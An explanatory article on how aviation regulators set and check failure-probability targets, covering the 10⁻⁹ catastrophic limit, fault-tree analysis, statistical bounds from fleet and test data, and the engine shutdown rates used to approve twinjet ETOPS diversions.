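# Checking Aviation Safety Targets Against In-Service Fleet Data, and Whether AI Could Be Checked the Same Way

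## What failure probabilities must aircraft systems meet?

Aviation regulators set numerical safety targets for airliner systems such as flight controls, engines, electrical power, hydraulics and instruments. The more harm a failure would do, the more rarely it may happen. For a failure that would normally destroy the aircraft, the limit is about once in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer has to argue that its design meets these targets before the aircraft carries passengers. The fleet then flies for decades, and its record confirms some predictions and contradicts others. AI developers face a related problem, since they too must judge a system before release and can then watch it in use.

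A regulator approves the design of an aircraft or engine by issuing a type certificate. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Their rules for the systems of large airliners are both numbered 25.1309 and are mostly the same. The main requirement is that a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. The corresponding numerical probabilities are not in the rules but in guidance on how to comply. The FAA's guidance is the advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), and EASA's is AMC 25.1309, whose 2021 version appears in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. Neither document is binding, and a manufacturer may propose another way to show that it meets the rule.

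### The severity classes

Both agencies set probability limits for failure conditions. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all thrust, caused by one or more failures. The agencies sort these conditions into five classes by how they affect the aircraft and the people in it, regardless of which part failed.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency in words | Average probability per flight hour |
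|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable: one or more times in the life of each aircraft | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, physical distress, possibly injuries | Remote: unlikely for any one aircraft, several times across many aircraft of the type | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
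| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, a crew too burdened to be reliable, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the pilots | Extremely remote: a few times in the life of the whole type | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable: not expected in the life of the whole type | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

American guidance treats the probability limits as approximate. The FAA may accept a result within a factor of two of the limit for a major failure condition, and within a factor of three for hazardous and catastrophic ones. A calculated probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ can therefore pass as extremely improbable. The ban on single failures is much stricter. Designers have to assume that any one part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and show that the aircraft survives. The FAA allows exceptions only in narrow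 cases, such as a failure so physically implausible that no one expects it ever to happen.

The United States only recently added the definitions to its regulations, through the FAA rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024. During the consultation, Canada's regulator argued that any failure condition that would cause a death should be classed as catastrophic. The FAA refused, citing long practice and the need to match Europe. A failure condition that would kill one passenger can therefore still be classed as hazardous, which allows it to be a hundred times more probable than a catastrophic one.

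### Where one in a billion comes from

The 10⁻⁹ figure was originally based on accident statistics. According to the FAA, the British aviation authority developed it in the 1960s from its work on Concorde. EASA gives much the same reasoning in its guidance.

In the past, airliners suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Failures of the aircraft's systems accounted for about a tenth of these accidents. New designs should do no worse, so all system failures together should cause no more than one serious accident in ten million hours. To test a design against that total, however, engineers would have to analyse every system on the aircraft numerically and add up the results, which the British authority considered onerous and somewhat impractical. It assumed instead that an aircraft has a hundred failure conditions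 that could be catastrophic, and it gave each an equal share of the total:

- 10⁻⁶ × 1/10 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system failures together
- 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition

The assumption of one hundred conditions is the weak step, and EASA admits that the number was assumed "arbitrarily". An aircraft with three hundred such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have a system accident rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, three times the intended total, even though every condition complied. If most conditions are far below their limits, the total will be much lower than intended.

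The starting accident rate is not firm either. An opinion article in Vertical, an aviation magazine, starts from roughly four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, counting all causes, and also assigns a tenth of them to systems. On those figures, a target of 10⁻⁷ requires a fourfold improvement, whereas on EASA's figures it only keeps the rate unchanged. Both accounts arrive at the same round number, so it seems best to read 10⁻⁹ as a design convention with a sensible origin, not a measured quantity.

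The FAA warns that the values are not goals or expectations for the accident rate. It has kept them unchanged since Concorde because it believes aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. That argument rests on the overall record of aircraft designed using both numbers and judgement, so it gives little reason to think that any particular one-in-a-billion prediction was right.

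### What the hourly average measures

The limits apply to the average probability per flight hour, which is the number of times a failure condition is expected to occur over the whole life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. Nobody can observe this for a new design, so engineers work from a typical flight. They estimate its length and calculate the probability that the failure condition occurs on it. If that probability varies between flights, they average it over a long run of flights. They then divide by the flight's length in hours, which puts short-haul and long-haul aircraft on the same scale. For example, a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ on a five-hour flight becomes 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

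An average failure probability can understate the risk on some flights because some failures are latent, meaning they go undetected when they occur. For example, a backup valve may stick and stay stuck until a mechanic tests it months later. The chance that an aircraft is flying with a failed backup rises between checks, so the last flights before a check are riskier than average.

Dividing by flight length also understates the risk of a failure that matters only in one phase of flight. Suppose a failure that can do harm only during landing has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Dividing by ten would give 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the catastrophic limit, even though a longer flight still has only one landing. The FAA therefore has manufacturers divide by one hour in such cases, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁹ and exceeds the limit. Anyone comparing a prediction with fleet data has to know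 which divisor the manufacturer used.

### Predicting compliance before service

The manufacturer begins with a functional hazard assessment. Its engineers list what each system does, ask what would happen if a function were lost or went wrong, and assign each failure condition to a severity class. For the hazardous and catastrophic classes, they usually then draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the failure condition and works down to the combinations of component failures that would produce it. They assign each component a failure rate, taken where possible from the service history of the same or similar parts. They multiply the probabilities within each combination, which is valid only if the failures are independent, and then add the results.

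An example in the FAA's circular has seven such combinations and a flight of 2.5 hours. One combination pairs a part that fails at 10⁻⁷ per hour with a second part that fails silently at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and goes 1,000 hours between checks. The probability that the first part fails during the flight is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the probability that the second has already failed can reach 4 × 10⁻³, so the probability of both is up to 10⁻⁹ per flight. The probabilities for all seven combinations add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is within the limit.

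The design still does not comply, because meeting the billion-hour figure alone is not enough. Where two failures would together be catastrophic and one of them can stay hidden for more than one flight, the rules now also cap the probability of the hidden (latent) failure at one in a thousand. In this design it is four in a thousand. EASA adopted the cap in 2020 and the FAA in 2024. The FAA explained that accidents and incidents had occurred partly because the old standards did too little to control latent failures.

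Some errors that occur on real aircraft have no probability in the fault tree. Both agencies consider it infeasible to put probabilities on mistakes by pilots or mechanics. If the crew can recognise the warning and the workload is tolerable, analysts assume the crew carries out the response. Complex systems cannot be tested exhaustively, so manufacturers address design and software errors through development assurance, a process of specifying, checking and testing that becomes more rigorous as the possible harm grows. This gives confidence that engineers have found and corrected their errors, but it does not produce a failure rate.

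Regulators use engineering judgement as well as calculated probabilities to decide whether a design complies. The FAA acknowledges that data on component failures are seldom precise enough for accurate estimates, and it says that meeting the numerical targets provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. For simple and conventional equipment with a good record, judgement may suffice without any calculation. Even a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

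### What service data might check

Continued airworthiness is the work of keeping a certified design safe after it enters service. Operators carry out the required maintenance, manufacturers investigate failures, and regulators order inspections or changes when they find a design unsafe. This work differs from a routine audit of the original predictions. According to the article in Vertical, no systematic process tests whether the assumptions in a safety assessment hold over the life of an aircraft type, although investigators may reopen the assessment after an accident. Both agencies describe one planned use of service data that benefits the manufacturer. If a new system lacked data at certification and the manufacturer added margin to compensate, later experience can justify relaxing that margin, for instance by lengthening the interval between checks.

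In principle, fleet data could check three things. The easiest is the rate of a component failure or of a precursor, a less serious and more frequent event that can lead to an accident. An important example is the in-flight shutdown of an engine, which happens often enough to be counted. The in-flight shutdown rate is the number of shutdowns divided by the hours the engines have run, usually stated per 1,000 engine-hours over the past 12 months. Regulators use it under the ETOPS rules, which govern how far from an airport a twin-engine airliner may fly.

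The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies to individual failure conditions, such as the loss of all thrust on a twin-engine aircraft, and their probabilities are far harder to check. If all the aircraft of a type together flew a hundred million hours, a failure condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.1 times on average, so a record with no occurrences is very weak evidence that the prediction was right.

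The British authority derived its limits for individual failure conditions from an accident rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. At that rate there would be about ten accidents in the same hundred million hours, enough for a rough comparison. Someone would first have to decide which accidents count, because Rule 25.1309 does not cover, for instance, the airframe's structure or engine rotors that burst through their casing, which other rules address. The comparison could also miss a problem with a single failure condition, since one that was ten times likelier than its limit would raise the overall rate by only about a tenth.

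Low component failure rates do not establish the probability of the failure condition they can cause. Suppose each engine of a twin shuts down once in 100,000 hours and a flight lasts five hours. If the shutdowns are independent, the probability that both engines stop on the same flight is (5 × 10⁻⁵)², or 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. Now suppose that one shutdown in a thousand has a cause that also stops the other engine. The FAA lists maintenance errors and fluid contamination among the possible common causes of failure. The aircraft would then lose all thrust about 2 × 10⁻⁸ times per flight hour, about 40 times as often as with independent shutdowns, but the engine shutdown rate would barely change.

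## How much flying does it take to check a failure probability?

Even a hundred million flight hours without a failure condition are weak evidence that it meets the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Analysts can calculate how weak with the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of events that happen independently of one another at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ per hour and the fleet flies T hours, the expected number of events is λT, and the probability of exactly k events is:

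P(k) = e^(−λT) × (λT)^k ÷ k!

The probability of seeing no events is e^(−λT). Over a hundred million hours, a failure condition exactly at the limit has a 90% chance of not occurring, and one ten times as likely as the limit allows still has a 37% chance of not occurring.

### The rule of three

Analysts usually summarise a record by its upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the observed events at a stated confidence. If there have been no failures in T hours, the 95% bound is the rate λ at which the probability of seeing none, e^(−λT), is 0.05. This gives λT = 3.0, so the bound is about 3/T, known as the rule of three. A hundred million hours without a failure give a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, thirty times the catastrophic limit. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

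As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the 95% means that if the rate were above the bound, the chance of a clean record would have been at most 5%. It is not the probability that the rate lies below the bound, which also depends on what engineers knew about the design beforehand.

When events do occur, the bound is the rate that would give a 5% chance of seeing that many events or fewer. It rises to 4.7/T for one event, 6.3/T for two and 7.8/T for three. The table gives the hours a fleet must fly to bring the 95% bound down to a given rate.

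| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Hours needed with no events | With one event | With three events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 470,000 | 780,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 47 million | 78 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 7.8 billion |

A new aircraft type can reach the top row fairly soon, and the ETOPS rules require experience on that scale, 250,000 engine-hours. The 3 billion hours in the bottom row are out of reach, and even they would be enough only for a design much better than its target. A failure condition with a true rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour would occur three times on average in that period, with only a 5% chance of not occurring at all. A design ten times better than the limit would have a 74% chance of having no events.

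### A real fleet

According to GE Aerospace's *GEnx-1B Engines Surpass 50 Million Flight Hours* (2026), the GEnx-1B, one of the engine models used on the long-haul Boeing 787, was averaging more than 600,000 flight hours a month in July 2026. The company does not specify whether these are engine hours or aircraft hours. The 787 has two engines, so each hour of flight counts as two engine hours.

The 600,000 figure is much more likely to be in engine-hours than aircraft-hours, given the number of engines. GE counts just over 2,700 engines in the GEnx family, including spares and the version on the four-engined Boeing 747-8. If the figure were in aircraft-hours, the 787 engines would run 1.2 million hours a month, or nearly 15 hours a day for every engine in the family. Leaving out the spares and 747 engines would raise that average further, which is hard to believe of aircraft that also need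 loading and maintenance. If the figure is in engine-hours, the average is a little over seven hours a day before leaving those engines out, which is reasonable for long-haul aircraft.

The aircraft therefore fly about 300,000 hours a month, or 3.6 million a year. At that rate, they would need a month of event-free flying to demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, a little over eight years for 10⁻⁷, and about 830 years for 10⁻⁹. A fleet twice the size would still need more than 400 years to demonstrate 10⁻⁹.

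The 50 million engine-hours so far correspond to roughly 25 million aircraft-hours. If a given failure condition has never occurred in that time, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 120 times the limit for catastrophic failure conditions.

Fleet data can contradict a prediction much sooner than they can confirm one. A failure condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour has only a 2.5% chance of occurring in 25 million hours, so a single occurrence would be a good reason to doubt the prediction. But investigators have to allow for the number of predictions. If an aircraft had a hundred such conditions, each exactly at its limit, the chance of at least one occurring in the same period would be about 92%. An analyst who picks out a condition after it has occurred will therefore overstate the evidence against its predicted probability.

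### Testing before service

The same arithmetic applies to testing a system before it enters service. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) worked through the case of programs that control such things as aircraft and reactors. Software does not wear out, and its faults are there from the start, but the inputs that trigger them arrive at varying times. Butler and Finelli could therefore model failures as random events at a constant rate.

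They considered a test that runs many copies of a system until a chosen number of failures has occurred. The test's expected length is the mean time to failure, multiplied by the number of failures and divided by the number of copies. Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour and implies a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. Waiting for one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years on one machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines.

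Waiting for one failure would not be enough either. If the testers set the pass mark so that a system that meets the target has only a 5% chance of being rejected, a system that fails ten times as often would still pass more than half the time. Cutting that risk to about 1% would mean waiting for three failures, which takes 342 years on 10,000 machines. Even with a looser target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the test would take 34 years.

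Butler and Finelli also examined ways around the problem. One is to plot how a program's failure rate falls as programmers fix each fault, then extrapolate. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would be enough to meet the ten-hour target at ten inputs a second. But the last faults would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

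Redundancy doesn't make a very low failure probability easier to check. If separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority, it fails only when at least two versions fail together. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about 10⁻⁸ times per hour. If they don't, the rate could be as high as 10⁻² per hour. The rate of joint failures has to be below the system's target, so measuring it is as hard as testing the whole system. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

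Faster testing helps only some systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program which receives one input a day, and can process a test input in a tenth of a second, could be tested in 16 months. A flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second, so at that processing speed testing it would be no faster than using it. Computers have since become much faster, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, accepted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that very long simulated tests had become feasible. The doubt is then whether the test equipment is trustworthy and recognises every failure.

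### What a clean record predicts

The same two researchers had earlier asked how long a system that has never failed is likely to go on without failing. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), they imagined an observer who knows nothing about the system and gives every possible failure rate equal weight. The observer then sees it run for t₀ hours without failure. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, multiplies the weight of each rate λ by e^(−λt₀), the chance that a system with that rate would have produced the clean record. High rates lose most of their weight. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over the new weights gives:

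P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another thousand, so establishing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires observing a billion first. On this reasoning, 25 million failure-free aircraft-hours on the 787s would give an even chance of another 25 million, or about seven more years at the present rate of flying.

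Littlewood and Strigini admit that giving every rate equal weight is unrealistic, since engineers know something about a system they have built. Their next example shows how much of a conclusion must rest on that knowledge. An observer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that the system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In the case they work out, the observer must already have put that chance at 46% before the test, so the test raised it by four percentage points.

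They thought 10⁻⁹ was a reasonable requirement for a critical system, given that an aircraft has many of them. For one such system on a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, it amounts to about a one in ten chance of a single catastrophic failure. But they objected that nobody could know a complex system had met the requirement until it had been used a very great deal.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

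A full Bayesian calculation requires the assessor to assign a prior probability to every possible failure rate, and few experts can justify that much detail. Analysts often use a mathematically convenient curve instead. When the record contains few or no failures, the shape of that curve can largely determine the answer.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some value. The analyst then considers every prior distribution consistent with that statement, updates each on the service record, and reports the least favourable result.

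*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) applies this to the belief that a system contains no dangerous faults. In one example, an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a safety system in a car model has no such faults. The cars then run for a year without a failure. The assessor has not estimated how often the system would fail if it did have faults, so the method uses the most damaging possibility.

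That possibility is neither very frequent nor very rare failure. Faults that caused frequent failures would almost certainly have shown up during the first year, and faults that almost never caused one would be unlikely to do so in the second. The worst case lies between them, where a faulty system has a 41% chance of getting through a year. The clean year then raises the probability of no faults from 50% to 71%, and the chance of a second clean year is:

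0.71 + 0.29 × 0.41 ≈ 0.83

If the assessor had started at 90%, the result would be 97%. Both results are much better than the 50% chance for Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer. The example also shows how an assumption that looks cautious can make an assessor less cautious. Someone who assumes that any faulty system would fail half the time it is used will take a handful of clean runs as near-proof that there are no faults.

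The method works well for modest targets. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider an expert who is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 2,000 uses. Before any testing, the remaining 1% of doubt limits the expert's safe claim to about one failure in 95 uses. After 50 clean uses, the claim improves to about one in 1,700. It can never become better than one in 2,000, however long the clean record, because the expert stated no belief about lower rates.

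A limit of one in a billion per hour takes much more flying to check. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a failure condition's true rate is at most 10⁻¹¹ per hour, a hundredth of the limit, and wants 95% confidence that it is below 10⁻⁹. The formula that Zhao and colleagues derived for road miles requires about 750 million event-free hours. That is a quarter of what the rule of three requires, but it would still take the GEnx-powered 787s about 210 years. Their 25 million hours so far would raise the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 90.2%, so almost all of it comes from the analysis done before the aircraft entered service. An assessor who began with only 10% confidence would need about 5 billion hours, more than the rule of three requires.

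In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed making the method useful for airliners by predicting over a shorter period. The Airbus A320 family had already made over 62 million flights, whereas a test programme before certification might provide a thousand. But a regulator certifying a new type initially needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger. In their slides on the same work, *Evaluating the Assessment of S/W Fault-Freeness*, Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini state that an assessor who is at least 90% sure there are no faults needs a failure-free record about a tenth as long as the period ahead. By that rule, a thousand test flights would cover roughly the first ten thousand flights in service.

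The argument plausibly explains why certification works, but it was presented as a theory still to be tested. It depends on believing that the software is fault-free, which is hard to support with data. If a development method had succeeded eight times out of eight, a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper would give an observer with no other knowledge a 90% probability that the ninth attempt would succeed. Nobody can be certain that the first eight products were fault-free, only that no fault has shown up yet. A single failure would also undo the argument, because it would prove that the software had a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength, since engineers do stop trusting a supposedly faultless product once it fails.

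### What every bound assumes

These calculations, from the rule of three to the conservative methods, normally assume that the product and the way people use it have not changed, that events are independent, and that someone detects every event. Fleets seldom meet all of these conditions exactly.

Airliners and their engines change throughout their lives. GE has upgraded the turbine blades and combustor coatings of the GEnx over the past decade, so its 50 million hours do not all belong to one design. Repairs are changes too, and can introduce new faults. Evidence from the old version counts in full only if the new version is certain to be at least as safe. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a 1% doubt about this meant the new version had to repeat more than a quarter of the original failure-free driving. Aircraft also change as they age, so hours flown by young aircraft are poor evidence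 about parts that wear out after twenty years.

A product's failure rate also depends on its environment. An engine that runs reliably over the North Atlantic may wear faster in dusty air, and an airline that switches to shorter flights will put its aircraft through more take-offs per flight hour. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example of driverless vehicles moving to new conditions. After 200 clean trials in the new conditions, the assessor's confidence was 84% without any earlier evidence. Adding 1,000 clean trials from the old conditions raised it only to about 90%.

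Independence fails when a common cause, such as a repeated maintenance error, produces several failures. If failures come in groups of five on average, a record of length T with no failures limits the rate of groups to 3/T, but the rate of failures only to 15/T. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends conservative inference to tests whose results may be related.

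Unreported failures weaken a bound, which rises in inverse proportion to the share of failures reported. If operators report only half of all failures, a record with none reported supports a bound of 6/T instead of 3/T. The loss of an airliner is always noticed, but investigators may not establish which failure condition caused it. A latent failure may go unrecorded until the next check.

Records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, analysed a monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. They compared two assessors who had the same limited prior beliefs and had seen the monitor fail once. The assessor who knew only that a failure had occurred could regain 95% confidence after enough further operation without failures. The assessor who also knew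 the type of failure could never regain that confidence, because the prior beliefs allowed for a system that was accurate overall but almost never failed in that way, and such a system was very unlikely to have produced the record. The less detailed record therefore led to the more optimistic conclusion, even though both assessors used a method designed to be cautious.

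## How do engine shutdown rates decide how far from an airport a twinjet may fly?

Under the ETOPS rules, regulators use the in-flight shutdown rate to help decide which oceans a twin-engine airliner, or twinjet, may cross and by what route. A twinjet can fly safely on one engine, but the second engine could also stop before the aircraft reaches an airport. Regulators therefore limit the diversion time, the time needed to reach a usable airport at single-engine speed in still air. Without special approval, the limit for American airlines is 60 minutes. At a single-engine speed of 400 knots, for example, the aircraft has to stay within 400 nautical miles of an airport, and a 180-minute limit extends this to 1,200.

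According to the preamble to its ETOPS rule (FAA, 2007), the FAA made its first exceptions in 1977, when it allowed diversion times of 75 minutes in the Caribbean. In June 1985, under pressure from airlines that wanted to fly twinjets between the United States and Europe, it published a formal process for approving diversion times of up to 120 minutes. It raised the maximum to 180 minutes in 1988, and the 2007 rule allowed even longer diversions. Airlines worldwide made fewer than 1,000 ETOPS flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004.

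An airline needs one approval for the combination of airframe and engine, which takes the shutdown rate into account, and another for its own maintenance, training and flight planning. Under the 1988 guidance, an airline normally had to operate the aircraft for a year before it could fly 120-minute routes, and then fly those for another year before moving to 180 minutes. Other equipment can also limit the permitted diversion. For instance, a cargo fire suppression system has to last for the longest diversion plus 15 minutes.

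### Calculating the shutdown rate

The manufacturer calculates the 12-month shutdown rate for the world fleet, which includes every aircraft with a given combination of airframe and engine, even those that never fly an ETOPS route. Every month it drops the oldest month's shutdowns and engine-hours and adds the newest.

In an example from the FAA, 100 twinjets each fly ten hours a day. They accumulate 730,000 engine-hours a year, so seven shutdowns give a rate of just under 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. An airline with ten of these aircraft accumulates 73,000 engine-hours, and a single shutdown puts its rate at 0.014. That shutdown stays in the airline's figure for a year. Approval of the aircraft depends on the world fleet's rate, which a single shutdown affects less.

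Nearly any cause of shutdown counts, including internal failure, ice, a bird or other object entering the engine, and a pilot's decision. Briefly switching an engine off and on again to clear a fault also counts, even if the engine then runs normally for the rest of the flight. An engine that goes out and relights automatically does not count. Neither does one that keeps running but produces less thrust than the crew wants. Such an engine might be of little use in a diversion, so the rate somewhat understates how often crews lose the use of an engine. Manufacturers must still include these events in the data they submit for approval.

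The FAA counts shutdowns only when the aircraft is in the air. EASA starts slightly earlier, at take-off decision speed, after which the crew is committed to flying. Boeing asked the FAA to divide by hours of flight instead of engine-hours, but the FAA refused because the industry was already tracking engine-hours when ETOPS began. Where engine-hours include running on the ground, the published rate will be a little lower than the rate per hour of flight.

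The rate also covers phases of flight that have little to do with long diversions. According to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2003), a proposal to change the tests for the Boeing 777, engines shut down during take-off at 6 to 16 times the average rate, and during climb at 2.5 to 4.5 times. They shut down least often in cruise, the phase that matters most for ETOPS. Regulators have still counted all shutdowns together, reasoning that correcting every cause makes the whole engine more reliable. Counting them all also gives regulators more events to work with.

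### From a shutdown rate to the risk of losing both engines

EASA sets out its reasoning in guidance called AMC 20-6. Revision 2 is *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Aeroplanes ETOPS Certification and Operation* (2010). *AMC-20 Amendment 21* replaced it with revision 3, known as AMC 20-6B, although an online EASA rules page still showed revision 2 in August 2026. Both revisions contain the same risk model and worked case, so the calculations below are the same under either.

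For diversions of up to 180 minutes, EASA starts from the accident record. An early review found that modern jets had about 0.3 × 10⁻⁶ fatal accidents per flight hour from all causes, or one every 3.3 million hours. ETOPS aircraft should do at least as well. EASA allows one hundredth of this rate, 0.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, for accidents in which both engines stop for independent reasons. The method resembles the British authority's derivation of 10⁻⁹ and has a similar weakness, since EASA justifies the one-hundredth share only as a proportion "previously considered appropriate".

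For longer diversions EASA uses a stricter target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the usual limit for a catastrophic failure condition. It explains that the older figure assumed higher shutdown rates than modern engines achieve. The probability of losing both engines, per flight hour, is then:

p = 2 × Cr × (T − t) × Mr × t ÷ T

- p is the probability per flight hour that both engines fail independently.
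- 2 is the number of engines that could fail first.
- Cr is the shutdown rate in cruise, which EASA takes as half the overall rate.
- Mr is the shutdown rate at maximum continuous thrust, which the remaining engine may have to produce during the diversion. EASA takes it as twice the overall rate.
- T is the longest planned flight, in hours.
- t is the diversion time, in hours.

The first part, 2 × Cr × (T − t), is the chance that one engine stops during the T − t hours in which the model allows for a first failure. The second part, Mr × t, is the chance that the other engine stops during the diversion. Multiplying them gives the probability for the whole flight, and dividing by T converts it to an hourly figure.

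EASA's worked case is a 20-hour flight on which an engine fails after ten hours, with another ten hours to the nearest airport. The overall shutdown rate is 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour, so Cr is 5 × 10⁻⁶ and Mr is 2 × 10⁻⁵:

- First engine: 2 × 5 × 10⁻⁶ × 10 = 10⁻⁴
- Second engine: 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 10 = 2 × 10⁻⁴
- Both: 10⁻⁴ × 2 × 10⁻⁴ = 2 × 10⁻⁸ per flight
- Per hour: 2 × 10⁻⁸ ÷ 20 = 10⁻⁹

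The formula ignores first failures in the last t hours of the flight and gives every earlier failure the longest possible diversion. In this case the two simplifications cancel out. Suppose the only airports are at the two ends of the route and the aircraft always heads for the nearer one. An engine could then fail at any time in the 20 hours, and the diversion would last five hours on average, which again gives 10⁻⁹.

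Because Cr is half the overall rate and Mr is twice it, the two adjustments also cancel. Writing r for the overall rate, the formula becomes:

p = 2 × r² × t × (T − t) ÷ T

The risk therefore rises with the square of the shutdown rate. Doubling the rate makes losing both engines four times as likely, which raises p on EASA's 20-hour flight from 10⁻⁹ to 4 × 10⁻⁹. Halving the rate reduces the calculated risk by more than most airlines could achieve by choosing routes closer to airports.

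The formula can also give the highest acceptable shutdown rate for a given diversion time. On a 20-hour flight with a target of 10⁻⁹, a three-hour diversion allows a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours and a ten-hour diversion allows 0.010. These rates match the two ends of the curve that European regulators use for diversions beyond 180 minutes.

The United States uses a single limit of 0.01 for all of these longer diversions. This is enough because, on a 20-hour flight, t × (T − t) is largest when t is ten hours, so an engine that meets the target for a ten-hour diversion meets it for every other diversion time. Once an engine met this limit, the FAA wanted the permitted diversion to depend only on other equipment. It would then not have to reassess the engines each time a manufacturer asked for a longer limit.

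The FAA had reached the figure of 0.01 with its own model. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) explains that the older American approach used only the maximum diversion time, as though the aircraft were always at the most remote point of its route. The newer model multiplies together the length of the route, the average distance to a diversion airport and the square of the engine failure rate. A working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots' unions compared several such models, and in each, a rate of about 0.01 was low enough to make diversion times practically unrestricted.

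All of these models assume that the two engines fail independently. EASA acknowledges that most accidents involving propulsion have other causes, such as fragments bursting out of an engine, a fault common to both engines, or crew error after one engine fails. Two twinjets lost all thrust when they ran out of fuel. One took off with too little fuel in 1983 and landed without power in North America. The other, an Air Transat Airbus A330, glided to the Azores in 2001 after its crew failed to notice a leak. The FAA responded in its 2007 rule by requiring a low-fuel warning on new ETOPS designs flown by two pilots. The formula accounts for neither case, so a low shutdown rate supports only part of the claim that total loss of thrust is extremely improbable.

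### The approval thresholds

The American limits are in an appendix to the airworthiness rules, the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*.

| Diversion time sought | Highest world-fleet rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Equivalent to one shutdown every |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, with corrective actions that would bring it to 0.02 | 20,000 engine-hours |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 engine-hours |
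| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 100,000 engine-hours |

One exception is an extension from 180 to 207 minutes in the North Pacific, which airlines may use when the normal diversion airports are unavailable. European regulators wanted the 0.01 limit to apply there. The FAA kept 0.02 because it regarded these flights as basically 180-minute operations.

The formula helps show what the limits achieve, although EASA derived its own curve for shorter diversions from an older expression. On a ten-hour flight with a three-hour diversion, a shutdown rate of 0.02 gives p = 1.7 × 10⁻⁹, within EASA's target of 3 × 10⁻⁹ for that range. With a two-hour diversion, a rate of 0.05 gives 8 × 10⁻⁹, well above the target. If corrective actions bring the rate down to 0.02, the figure falls to 1.3 × 10⁻⁹. The 120-minute approval is therefore hard to justify on the observed rate alone and depends on the manufacturer's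 fixes working.

Before the FAA considers the rate, the world fleet must normally have accumulated at least 250,000 engine-hours. The FAA may accept fewer if the manufacturer can show compensating factors, such as experience with the same engine on another aircraft. EASA normally asks for 100,000 engine-hours for a new engine and 50,000 for one derived from an engine already approved for ETOPS, both with 12 months of service. It considers that modern engines have reached a stable level of reliability by then. EASA bases these thresholds on an engineering argument about how quickly early faults appear, not on a target level of statistical confidence.

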